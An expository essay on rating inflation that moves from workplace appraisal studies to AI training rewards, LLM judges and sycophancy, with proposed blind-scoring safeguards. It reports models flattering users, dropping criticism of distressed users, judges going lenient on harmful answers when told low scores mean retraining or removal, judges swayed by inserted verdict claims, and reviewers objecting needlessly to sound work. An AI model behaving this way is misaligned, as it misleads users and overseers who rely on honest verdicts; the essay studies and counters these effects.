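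Here w is the supervisor's concern for the employee, and g is what the employee gains from each extra rating point, in money or in satisfaction. The supervisor's own care for accuracy is a, and p is any payment for accuracy. Because the error is squared, a rating two points off carries four times the penalty of a rating one point off.

Raising the rating slightly brings a benefit of w · g per point. It also brings a cost per point of (a + p) times the distance by which the rating already exceeds the supervisor's best estimate. The supervisor keeps going up until the cost equals the benefit, which gives

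rating = best estimate of performance + w · g / (a + p).

The supervisor's best estimate combines what they expected beforehand with what they observed. Suppose employees average 5 on a ten-point scale with a variance of 4, and a single observation also has an error variance of 4. The two sources are then equally reliable, so the best estimate for an employee seen performing at 3 is 4. Let w be 0.5 and a be 1, and let each rating point be worth 2 to the employee when pay depends on it.

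| Situation | Best estimate | Lift | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on the rating | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Same, and the supervisor is paid for accuracy (p = 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Nothing depends on the rating (g = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pay depends on the rating, and four observations average 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.4 |

When ratings affect employees' pay and raters aren't rewarded for accuracy, an employee who seems weak gets an average rating. Paying raters for accuracy halves this inflation but can't eliminate it, and the payment, p, would have to reach 9 to reduce it to 0.1. The inflation disappears when ratings no longer affect pay.

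Even without consequences, the supervisor gives a 4 to someone who seemed to perform at 3, and would give a 6 to someone who seemed to perform at 7. This is compression rather than leniency, because the high rating moves down as well as the low one moving up. It comes from sensible caution about limited evidence. More observations reduce the compression, as the last row shows, but don't change the one-point lift.

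Attaching consequences to ratings makes them less informative as well as higher. An employer could correct for this if every supervisor inflated ratings by the same amount, but supervisors who care more about their employees inflate them more, and the employer can't see how much each one cares. A rating of 5 might come from an indulgent supervisor whose best estimate was 4 or from an indifferent one whose best estimate was 5.

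### Whether uncertainty causes leniency

*Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) gives uncertainty a larger role. The manager in its model also wants to be accurate, but feels worse about rating someone too low than about rating them too high by the same amount. This manager would give the right rating if they knew it, but when unsure, they aim high to guard against rating someone too low.

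If underrating feels λ times as bad as overrating, the manager's best choice is a rating with a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being at least as high as the employee's true performance. In Golman and Bhatia's example, a manager, Alice, finds underrating six times as bad, so she picks a rating with a 6/7 chance of being high enough. Her employees average 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and her measure of their performance has a typical error of 6. Bob appears to perform at 40. Alice's best estimate is 43.6, since he probably had some bad luck, and she adds 5.1 points to guard against underrating him, which gives a rating of 48.7. Barry appears to perform at 60, and the same reasoning gives him 61.5.

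The two theories differ on whether better information reduces leniency. In the ten-point example, Prendergast and Topel's supervisor adds one point however many observations there are. Golman and Bhatia's manager would also add one point after one observation if λ were about 3.2, but only 0.63 points after four. Golman and Bhatia therefore recommend clearer criteria and less noisy measures to reduce leniency. If Prendergast and Topel are right, those measures will help managers tell good work from bad but won't make them less generous.

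Both theories predict the purpose effect, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Golman and Bhatia show that when pay depends on the rating, a manager's sympathy makes them dislike underrating, and that this leniency disappears when pay doesn't depend on the rating.

### An experiment with bonuses and accuracy pay

Kusterer and Sliwka tested these predictions on Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk. They had 780 people type the text shown in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Other participants acted as supervisors, and each rated one worker from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly, so the researchers could measure inflation exactly. The supervisors saw the average for all workers and their own worker's results on either one or four of the ten pages.

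In some conditions, each rating point earned the worker 2 cents, at no cost to the supervisor. In some conditions, the supervisor lost money for inaccurate ratings. An error of 10 points cost 4 cents, and an error of 50 points cost a dollar.

| Rating sets worker's bonus | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | Average rating minus average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | +0.7 |
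| No | Yes | 1 | +0.2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | +8.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | +4.2 |
| Yes | No | 4 | +7.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | +3.3 |

Without a bonus, ratings were accurate on average. The bonus raised them by 8.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation, which is close to the average effect in the meta-analysis. The supervisors rated strangers anonymously and had no reason to expect further contact, so fear of retaliation for low ratings can't explain the increase. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found little effect, perhaps because nobody's money depended on the ratings.

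Accuracy pay removed about half of the increase in raw average ratings, and about two-thirds after an adjustment for the results each supervisor happened to see. The exact share is uncertain, but when a bonus was at stake, supervisors with accuracy pay clearly gave lower ratings than those without it, by 5.9 points after the same adjustment. That is an impressive effect for such a small incentive. A supervisor who overrated a worker by 10 points lost 4 cents, and the worker gained 20 cents.

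When no bonus depended on the ratings, paying raters for accuracy had no detectable effect on the average rating, because there was no leniency to remove. Kusterer and Sliwka conclude that safeguards such as calibration committees, in which managers review one another's ratings, matter most when money depends on the ratings.

Supervisors who saw four pages instead of one gave ratings that were only 1.2 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They did use the extra information, since their ratings rose by about 0.72 points for each extra point of observed performance, compared with 0.49 for those who saw one page. So better information reduced compression but left most of the leniency in place, as Prendergast and Topel's model predicts.

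This result is evidence against Golman and Bhatia's account but doesn't refute it. Judging by the standard error, the data fit anything from a drop of nearly 5 points to a rise of about 2. The supervisors also knew exactly what counted as good performance, which managers often don't. Golman and Bhatia cite a field study by Bol (2011) that found more bias where information was hard to gather and managers were close to their employees.

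The bonus also made the ratings much less useful. They accounted for 18% of the differences in workers' true performance without it and 7.5% with it. Accuracy pay brought the figure back up to 13%, and accuracy pay combined with four pages raised it to 26%.

The model wrongly predicted that supervisors who care more about others would inflate ratings more, especially when a bonus was at stake. Kusterer and Sliwka measured concern for others by having supervisors divide money between themselves and a random worker. More generous supervisors did give higher ratings when neither side's pay depended on the rating. But the gap didn't widen when a bonus was at stake, and it almost disappeared when supervisors were paid for accuracy.

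Generous supervisors also made smaller errors overall, apparently because they put in more effort. *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that supervisors classed as prosocial spent 110 seconds on the rating page, while more self-interested ones spent 86. An employer who replaced generous supervisors with more self-interested ones might therefore get worse ratings.

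### From pay to training rewards

The formula requires only a term that rises with the rating and a term that penalises error. A training reward can contain both, so the formula can apply to an AI assistant even though it has no raises to hand out and may feel no sympathy for anyone. What follows is inferred from the formula and has not been confirmed here by any experiment on a trained assistant.

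Suppose a developer trains an assistant to score drafts, and the reward for each score is

k · score − ½ c × (score − trusted score)².

Here k is the extra reward per point that comes from users liking higher scores. It is the weight the developer puts on user approval multiplied by how much approval rises per point, so it corresponds to w · g. The weight on accuracy, c, corresponds to p.

The earlier formula for idealised preference training, in which β is the strength of training, also applies to this reward. If the original model's scores for a draft form a bell curve with variance v around the best estimate, then the average score after training is

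best estimate + k / (c + 1/(βv)).

This is the supervisor's formula with the pull of the original model, 1/(βv), in place of the supervisor's own care for accuracy. With k, v and β all equal to 1, the assistant adds one point to every draft's rating if the reward ignores accuracy (c = 0), and half a point if c is 1.

This restraint, unlike a supervisor's conscience, weakens as training gets stronger. If β rises to 4, the lift grows to 4 points without an accuracy term but only to 0.8 with one. The accuracy term keeps the lift from exceeding k/c however hard the developer trains, while the formula sets no limit without it.

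OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update loosely fits the formula. Adding users' clicks to the reward raises k, and weakening the main reward signal lowers c. But most of the model's replies contained no score.

Real training will depart from the formula in other ways. Users may distrust a perfect 10, so approval may stop rising near the top of the scale. The original model may already be lenient, and the lift would then add to existing inflation. The accuracy term also does harm if the "trusted" scores are inflated, because it then pulls the assistant's ratings towards the wrong level.

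A developer can set the weight on approval, whereas an employer can't adjust how much a supervisor cares about an employee. In the limit where training overwhelms the original model, halving that weight reduces the lift as much as doubling the weight on accuracy.

### Telling LLM judges what their verdicts will cause

A rater can also learn about consequences from the prompt. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the verdicts of LLM judges. Three judges each labelled the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a request), for 18,240 judgements in all. The answers included good ones, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones.

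The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. Each of the other prompts added one consequence, which was that low scores would cause the evaluated model to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently removed from use, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users. The judge scored the same answers under every prompt.

The largest effects on the two safety benchmarks came from subtly harmful answers to HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers labelled unsafe.

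| Judge | Share labelled unsafe at baseline | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to removal | High scores lead to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1's detection rate, which fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, so the model let through about 15 more of the 150 answers. All nine changes in the table are towards leniency, which looks much like a purpose effect.

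But sympathy for the evaluated model explains the details poorly. Permanent removal is more serious than retraining, so a sympathetic judge should be more lenient when the model faces removal. On these answers, none of the three judges was more lenient under threat of removal than under threat of retraining, and DeepSeek-R1 was considerably less lenient.

Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of release to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model could then harm millions of people, but it made them more lenient. This is less surprising under the rater's-choice formula, where a reward for high scores raises g just as a penalty for low scores does. Supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's study also inflated ratings to earn workers a bonus. But any concern for the public should have pushed the judges' scores down, and the figures show no sign of that effect.

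The overall pattern is also weaker than the headline result. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks as lenient, but they include those with no change. Their full results show that the share labelled unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Falls still clearly outnumber rises, although the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same baseline verdicts. Nearly all of the effect comes from HarmBench, where the average change was −2.7 points, compared with about −0.5 on WildGuard.

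On a third benchmark, made up of ordinary questions, judges became harsher towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals unsafe at baseline and 66% when low scores meant removal. A judge trying to spare the evaluated model would be unlikely to become harsher.

The experiment also lacks a control that would separate the effect of consequences from that of other added text. Every consequence prompt contained a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" about an evaluation of AI models, while the baseline had nothing comparable. A prompt of similar length that described the evaluation without any consequences would show whether the stakes matter. The results show that this kind of context can change verdicts, mostly towards leniency, but not why. The judges are open models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

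Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But they searched for a list of keywords, including "consequence" and "permanently". It would be surprising if neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of potentially harmful answers, so the search itself may have failed.

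Other text in a prompt can make judges too harsh. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted claims about the right verdict into the prompts of judges that check the work of AI agents. On four of five datasets, claims that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than claims that it had succeeded. The claims had the most effect when placed in the system prompt or in a final message from the user, and about half as much when placed in the middle of the record under review. Statements of fact swayed the judges far more than requests to check for a problem.

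### Keeping consequences out and rewarding accuracy

The simplest precaution is to leave consequences out of a judge's prompt. A judge can score the work from the rubric without being told that a low score will delay a product launch. This takes no extra effort, so it is worth doing even though the evidence for the effect is mixed. A developer who inherits a long prompt can test it by having the judge score the same items with the full prompt, with the consequences deleted, and with neutral text of the same length in their place.

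An assistant in conversation can't avoid consequences so easily. When a user says she will quit her job if her business plan is good, the assistant should consider that in its advice but should not score the plan higher because of it. A developer could have the model score the plan in a separate request that contains only the plan and the rubric, then give that score to the assistant before it replies. This brings g close to zero when the model chooses the score, but someone would still need to test whether the final reply accurately reflects that score.

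Developers can also apply the idea of accuracy pay in training by rewarding the assistant for agreeing with trusted scores. The penalty for disagreeing should apply to both overrating and underrating, as it did for the supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's study, because penalizing only overrating would teach the assistant to be too harsh. The penalty also has to be large relative to the reward for approval, since the ratio of the two sets the limit on inflation. The training examples should include plenty of weak work, which an assistant with compressed scores overrates most. Developers should keep some anchor items out of training to test whether the assistant has learned to judge new work.

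Rewarding accuracy won't stop scores from clustering near the average. If an assistant sees only a summary of a business plan and is penalized by the square of its error, it will do best by keeping its score near the average. It needs more evidence, such as the full plan and its accounts, before it can safely give a very low or very high score.

The purpose effect also applies to the experts who supply the trusted scores. Jawahar and Williams advise researchers to collect new ratings purely for research whenever they can, and to avoid ratings a company has used for pay or promotion. A developer who uses teachers' official grades or managers' appraisals as an anchor set may train the assistant to reproduce the inflation in those scores. It is safer to pay experts to score the work again in confidence, and to tell them that their scores won't affect the people whose work they are scoring.

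## Facing the person rated, and judging without knowing who they are

Managers usually have to show employees their ratings and explain them, which tends to push the ratings up. Chambers (2003), in *Leniency Bias in the Performance Appraisal Process*, cites work by Klimoski and Inks (1990) showing that raters give higher ratings on average when they must justify them to the ratee. This accountability to the ratee can have this effect even when no raise depends on the rating.

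A manager who has to tell an employee that their reports are careless may inflate the rating for any of three reasons. The manager may fear the employee's reaction, such as an argument, a formal complaint or months of resentment. The manager may want to spare the employee's feelings, or may find such meetings unpleasant and want to get this one over with. These motives call for different remedies. Anonymous ratings would help a manager who fears resentment but not one who hates to hurt people, and practice at difficult conversations would mostly help with the discomfort.

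### One essay and three ways to deliver the feedback

Jeffries and Hornsey separated some of these motives in an experiment with 263 undergraduates, described in BPS Research Digest's *Who are you protecting when you praise a dud performance?* (2012). The students rated another student's essay on media violence. Some expected to give their feedback face to face, some expected the writer to receive it anonymously, and some knew the writer would never see it.

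| Delivery | Can the writer blame the rater? | Can the feedback hurt the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous | No | Yes |
| Never delivered | No | No |

Raters who didn't much like themselves were most positive face to face, less positive when anonymous and least positive when the writer would never see the ratings. Raters with high self-esteem gave much the same feedback in all three conditions. The writer reads both face-to-face and anonymous feedback, so wanting to spare the writer can't fully explain why raters with low self-esteem were more positive face to face. The difference suggests that they were protecting themselves, perhaps because people who doubt that others like them worry more about giving offence. The experiment doesn't show whether they feared the writer's dislike or just the awkwardness of the meeting.

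Ratings dropped further when nobody would deliver the feedback. This might show kindness, because an anonymous rater has only the writer's feelings to consider. The researchers also offer a less flattering explanation: raters with low self-esteem felt better about themselves after marking someone else's essay harshly. Since either could explain the drop, it is only weak evidence of kindness. The raters also had information about the writer's self-esteem, but were no gentler when it was low.

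If some people mark too harshly when the ratee will never know, comparing managers' official ratings with their confidential ones will overstate the inflation.

### What managers thought and what they wrote

Padgett (1988), in *Performance Appraisal in Context*, made this comparison with real appraisals. She recruited 124 managers at a large university in the American Midwest and analysed the results for 115 of them. After about half an hour of informal conversation, each manager rated an employee on the usual form. Padgett promised that nobody in the organisation would see this rating. The manager then gave her a copy of the employee's latest official appraisal. She excluded three managers who thought the employee's work had changed since that appraisal.

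More than 70% of the managers had given the employee a higher official rating than their private one on at least one aspect of the job. This figure probably exaggerates deliberate inflation, because anyone who fills in seven or more ratings twice, weeks apart, will change a few by chance. The official rating was lower in 35% of the cases where the two differed. If all of those were chance, and chance raises ratings as often as it lowers them, it would also explain 35 of the 65 higher ratings in every 100 differences. That would leave 30 as deliberate inflation, or more if some managers lowered ratings on purpose.

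Pay can't explain much of this inflation, since union contracts set most employees' raises. Managers inflated ratings more when they expected the employee to take the appraisal badly. For each standard deviation more constructive they expected the reaction to be, inflation was 0.29 standard deviations lower. Managers who felt freer to be honest also inflated ratings less (0.22), and they felt freer when they could support a rating with specific examples of the employee's work.

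The link with the expected reaction is plausible but needs confirmation, because Padgett added it to her model after seeing the data. The questions about honesty are also hard to interpret. Managers who most wanted the employee to like them reported feeling freer to be honest, the opposite of what she had predicted.

Nearly 70% of the managers didn't distort the employee's overall rating, even though many had inflated ratings of particular aspects. An overall rating of "outstanding" required a written explanation, while the same rating on one aspect didn't. This requirement may have led managers to inflate the aspect ratings instead of the overall one, because doing so took less effort. An assistant could similarly inflate its ratings of particular aspects if a developer checks only its final score.

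### Discomfort, agreeableness and unwanted news

*Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* (1993) reports a study in which 178 business students completed a 20-item questionnaire about their discomfort with appraisal and rated the other members of their groups after each of three projects. Students who were lenient on one project tended to be lenient on the others, and their discomfort scores predicted how lenient they were.

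The evidence that agreeable people rate more leniently is weaker, so kindness doesn't necessarily make a rater lenient. Chambers measured students' agreeableness and empathy in a laboratory study and varied whether they had to answer for their ratings. None of his hypotheses about how personality and accountability would combine received full support. In Kusterer and Sliwka's study, more generous supervisors didn't respond more strongly to a worker's bonus.

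Psychologists have studied people's reluctance to give bad news since 1970. They call it the MUM effect, because people keep mum about unpleasant messages. *Keeping mum in clinical supervision*, by Scarff, Bearman and colleagues, reviews this research for doctors who assess trainees. People delay bad news, soften it or avoid giving it at all. In a 2006 study, over half of the school principals interviewed admitted that they had at first ignored or avoided the problem of a failing teacher, and one had begged the students to behave. The review finds mixed evidence on whether anonymity helps. It also describes early experiments in which people were reluctant to pass on bad news even on someone else's behalf, so having a different person deliver a judgment doesn't guarantee that it gets delivered.

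Waung and Highhouse (1997) suggested that people inflate feedback to avoid conflict and to cushion the other person's discomfort. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) cites that work and adds that people also misjudge how much others want feedback. In its pilot study, only 2.6% of people mentioned the food or lipstick on a survey administrator's face. In five experiments with 1,984 participants, people underestimated how much others wanted to hear about such problems, especially because they underestimated how useful the feedback would be. Imagining the other person's point of view improved their estimates. In a public-speaking contest with prize money, speakers who received less constructive feedback improved less.

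These experiments dealt with problems that the person didn't know about and could fix. A founder who has already spent her savings may be less eager to hear that her business plan is poor. Telling the rater that criticism is welcome also helps only partly. Scarff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people passed on more bad news after learning that the recipient wanted it, but still held some back. A user who asks an assistant to "be brutally honest" may likewise get only part of the criticism.

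### What facing the user can mean for a model

In the writing that models learn from, people probably criticise a plan more freely when its author is an absent stranger than when its author is present. In early preference data, people were also more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. An assistant has no career to protect, but it may have learned from these sources to judge a plan more leniently when its author is present.

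Cheng, Yu and colleagues describe this in terms of politeness. They define social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to maintain. Using their benchmark, ELEPHANT, they found high rates of it in 11 models.

Researchers can find out what a model responds to by changing one cue at a time, such as whether the plan is the user's or whether the user mentions being lonely. *Syco-bench* includes a test of how much more a model favours an idea when it is attributed to the user rather than to someone else. Models differed substantially on this test, and their results correlated only weakly with those on the benchmark's other tests, such as siding with the user against a friend. A developer therefore needs to test for this bias directly.

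### The same conduct from a stranger and from the user

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In one condition, the model commented on the actions of "the narrator", and the researchers took the majority verdict across five wordings. In the other, the model received the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each response implied that the person had done wrong, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

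| Model | Found the narrator at fault | Dropped that criticism when the narrator was the user | Criticised only the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% |

The third column is a share of the posts where the model had found fault, and the last column is a share of the posts where it hadn't. The last column is based on few posts, only 12 for Claude, but the difference between the two columns is large.

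In one example, a juror recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, kept quiet and pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when it assessed him as the narrator, but when the juror was the user, it said that the experience must have been surprising and intense, and that telling the court "might have been beneficial".

This comparison is flawed, though, because only the prompt about the narrator asked for an evaluation. The user's version was just the post, so some criticism may be missing because nobody asked for it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the form of a message can matter a great deal. Three models showed almost no sycophancy when the user put a claim as a question, but the level was 24 percentage points higher when the user expressed the same claim in another form. But asking for an opinion can increase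 excessive praise, as adding "What do you think?" did in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues. A better test of the effect of authorship would add the same request for an evaluation to both versions of the post.

Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about mood, because neither side of that comparison included a request for an evaluation. They told the model about the user's recent emotional state, either in the system prompt or in an earlier message from the user. This made most models hold back more criticism. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of holding back rose by 17 to 25 percentage points on the posts about conflicts. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models. Often the model avoided taking any position rather than approving of what the user had done.

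Li and colleagues cite research in which users' expressions of sadness made models agree more often with false beliefs, and fine-tuning the models to be warm strengthened the effect. Jeffries and Hornsey's raters ignored the writer's self-esteem, so in this respect the models look more like people who want to spare the recipient's feelings. Warmth may also do more harm in models than it seems to do in people.

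*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with incorrect opinions significantly more when they were introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe". Claims of expertise made no such difference, so the models seemed to respond to whose opinion it was rather than how much the person claimed to know. The opinions concerned matters of fact, though, not judgements of quality.

### When a model finds the flaws anyway

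*Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) found almost no flattery when AI models reviewed research methods. Furtmann and Gerard wrote ten descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models for structured reviews and varied how confident or expert the user claimed to be. The models passed a flawed description as sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews, and the user's confidence didn't make this more likely.

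The models were far worse at recognising sound work. Anthropic's models recommended major revisions to the corrected descriptions in 14.5% of reviews, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. A reviewer who objects to about half of all sound work will seldom approve a flawed piece, so the near absence of false reassurance is less impressive than it looks. Users who expressed high confidence received more unnecessary objections.

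Still, the study shows that a user's confidence doesn't always lead to approval. Unlike in the Reddit test, the user requested a review, the review had a fixed structure, and each flaw was a definite technical error. Business plans fall between the two, because missing costs are a definite error but the strength of an idea is a matter of judgement. A developer shouldn't assume that an assistant that catches statistical mistakes will also be frank about a weak idea, and should test it on both sound and flawed work.

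### Names on the work

Authorship can also affect a verdict when the author isn't the user. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, which included no author's name, a human name (Sergey or Chen) or the name of an AI model. Each model rated each version 152 times, for 10,944 ratings.

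The average effects were small. Labelling a text as AI-written instead of giving it a neutral name or "Sergey" lowered the score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Effects on individual texts were larger, with a change of label moving a text's average score by up to 0.39 points for the GPT model, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. Some of these effects cancelled out across texts, so bias against a particular person's work can occur even when the average effect is close to zero. For example, Gemini rated one text 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey" and another 0.35 points lower.

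These labels named an author but never said that the author was the user, so their effect doesn't measure flattery. It does show that a model can respond to an irrelevant detail as small as a file name. In a small check with one text, the way the text reached the model mattered even more. Claude's average score for the version without an author's name was 3.56 through one service, 5.57 through another and 4.77 as an uploaded file. Developers who compare blind scores with scores from a conversation should therefore deliver the work the same way both times.

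Models may also judge their own work differently. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges tended to score the same work higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as someone else's, although feasibility ratings showed the opposite pattern. Users often ask an assistant for a verdict on a draft that it helped to write.

### Scoring first and replying second

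Author-blind scoring means scoring work without any sign of who made it or what they hope to hear. Telling the assistant to ignore the author is simpler but may not be enough, because *Prestige over merit* (2025) reviews evidence that instructions to be fair often reduce bias only superficially. The assistant's explanations won't reliably reveal the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, a model's or of unknown origin, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons.

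A developer can instead use the separate scoring request already suggested for hiding consequences, and add steps to make sure the verdict survives the conversation:

1. Take the work out of the conversation, along with any facts needed to judge it, such as its purpose and audience. Leave out names, file names, claims of ownership, hopes and the user's mood.
2. In a fresh conversation, have the model score the work against a rubric and list the most serious faults, with the passage that shows each one.
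3. Freeze the overall score, the scores for separate qualities and the list of faults, so that the rest of the conversation can't change them.
4. Give this verdict to the assistant together with the user's original message, and have it write the reply.
5. Have another model read only the reply and estimate the score it conveys. If the estimate is much too high or the reply omits a serious fault, have the assistant rewrite it.

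The first step should also remove any score already given to the work, including the user's own ("I'd say it's a 9"). *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that leaving an earlier judge's score in view compromised the next judgement. The earlier scores in that experiment were all below the pass mark and came with a note about the number of attempts, so the results don't show how much a user's 9 would raise the next score, but removing it has no downside.

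The developer's system can still reconsider a frozen verdict. If the founder replies that the costs are in an appendix, the system should score the complete plan in another blind request. If she replies only that she worked very hard on it, the score should stay the same.

The most direct test of this approach is *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). It took 60 disputes between two people and presented each dispute with either person as the user and either side's story first, which made 240 prompts. This design separates how a model judges the dispute from its bias toward the user. Suppose a model sides with a tenant 80% of the time when the tenant is the user and 40% of the time when the landlord is. On average it favours the tenant 60% of the time, which reflects its judgment of the merits. It also sides with the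 user 80% of the time when the user is the tenant and 60% when the user is the landlord, an average of 70%, compared with 50% for a model without this bias.

The two models tested in this study could put the dispute to a copy of themselves that didn't know which side the user was on, and both mostly deferred to the copy's decision. That is encouraging, because a blind verdict is useless if the assistant ignores it in the conversation. But an assistant has less room to soften its judgment when it sides with one party in a dispute than when it writes a page of comments on a draft.

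### What blinding removes

Removing the author's name can slightly change how strictly a judge scores. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* ranked work of unknown origin lowest, and Popov found that texts with a human name tended to score higher than texts without one. But *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found no detectable difference in scores between economics papers with randomly chosen authors' names and papers with no name. A developer can correct for any such shift in a particular judge by removing names from the anchor set too, then adjusting the judge's blind scores against the experts' scores.

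Blinding also removes information that is needed for good feedback. A beginner and a professional may deserve the same score for the same plan but need different advice. The praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues consider warranted also depends on what one would expect from that user. The assistant can use most of this information in the fourth step, when it decides what to explain and what to encourage, without changing the score.

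Some facts about the author should affect the score. An investor would reasonably care whether the founder of a restaurant has ever run one. If the rubric covers the founder's experience, the blind request can include "the founder has managed two restaurants" without adding that the founder is the user and is hoping for good news. The judge also needs to know what the plan is for, so that a plan for a small family café doesn't lose points because it won't grow into a chain.

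Anonymity can fail as well. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only the titles and abstracts of recent papers and found that the models could narrow down the likely author from five experts in the field. This is a serious problem for journals, but it probably matters less for an assistant, which doesn't know most users by their research and whose main bias comes from the author's presence in the conversation. Memory of past chats increases the risk, because the assistant may recognise the café it discussed with the user last week. The blind request should run without that memory.

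### Softening in the reply

A correct blind score can still turn into a flattering reply. Suppose experts would give a plan 3 out of 10, the model gives it 4 when blind and 6 when talking to the author, and the reply reads like a 7. One point of the inflation comes from poor judgement, two from the author's presence and one from the wording. Freezing the blind score removes the two points that come from the author's presence. But the pressure that caused them may then inflate the wording, much as the managers in Padgett's study left the overall rating alone and raised the others. So the list of faults needs as much protection as the score.

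Some softening is harmless and may even help. Scarff and colleagues cite a modelling study of organisations in which a little sugarcoating improved communication but too much damaged it. For the café plan, "You've chosen a good location, but the plan leaves out rent and wages, so the profit forecast can't be right" is polite and still conveys a low score. "You might consider expanding the section on costs" mentions the same fault but makes fixing it sound optional.

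The model that reads the reply in the fifth step should detect this difference if it isn't shown the frozen score, which could anchor its estimate. Its estimates will also be lenient, so a developer should first compare them with those of several people who have read the same replies. The model should also report when a reply conveys no verdict. The models in the study by Li and colleagues often avoided judging distressed users, and a check for false praise alone would miss those replies.

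## Evaluators whose own standing depends on those they evaluate

Blind scoring keeps the author from influencing a verdict, but the author may still decide whether the rater stays in business. For example, drivers who need an emissions test can often choose the garage. Hubbard (2002) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that Californian drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

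This can make a whole trade more lenient even if no garage tries to please its customers and no customer looks for an easy test. Suppose strict and lenient garages start with half the customers each and never change their standards. Strict garages lose 30% of their customers every year and lenient ones lose 10%, and the customers who leave split evenly between strict and lenient garages. The strict garages' share falls from 50% to 45% after one year and 33% after five, and eventually settles at 25%. If struggling garages also copy successful ones, the strict share falls further.

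Research on flattery between people usually treats it as a deliberate strategy, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that sycophancy in AI works differently. The garages show that leniency can spread without any strategy, as long as the people being rated reward it.

### Teachers and their students

At many universities, students rate the teachers who grade them, and a teacher's promotion may depend partly on those ratings. A strict grader therefore risks lower ratings. In *Effects of Grades and Disconfirmed Grade Expectancies on Students' Evaluations of Their Instructor*, Holmes (1972) gave some students lower grades than they had expected. These students rated the instructor's teaching worse, including aspects unrelated to grading. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) found in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* that students also rated professors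 lower after Wellesley capped average grades.

Professors' dependence on student ratings would matter less if those ratings mostly reflected how much students learned. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, tested this with 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses, and everyone in a course takes the same exams. Professors whose students did well in the current course received better ratings, but the students of highly rated professors tended to do worse in the advanced courses that followed.

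The result shows that students rewarded what they could see at the time, such as a good exam result, even when it meant they learned less later. It isn't about lenient grading, because the shared exams left these professors little room to hand out easy grades. An assistant's users are in a similar position to these students when they rate its feedback before acting on it.

### Buyers and sellers who rate each other

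On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and each rating appeared immediately. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, found that about 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. Most of those buyers were presumably satisfied, but an unhappy buyer had a reason to keep quiet, because the seller could retaliate with a negative rating.

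In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, tracked a second set of ratings that was already anonymous before the change and found that these ratings went up. Retaliation had never been a threat there, so the ratings probably rose because sellers improved their service once buyers could complain openly. A remedy for leniency can therefore raise average ratings, because the people being rated respond to honest criticism.

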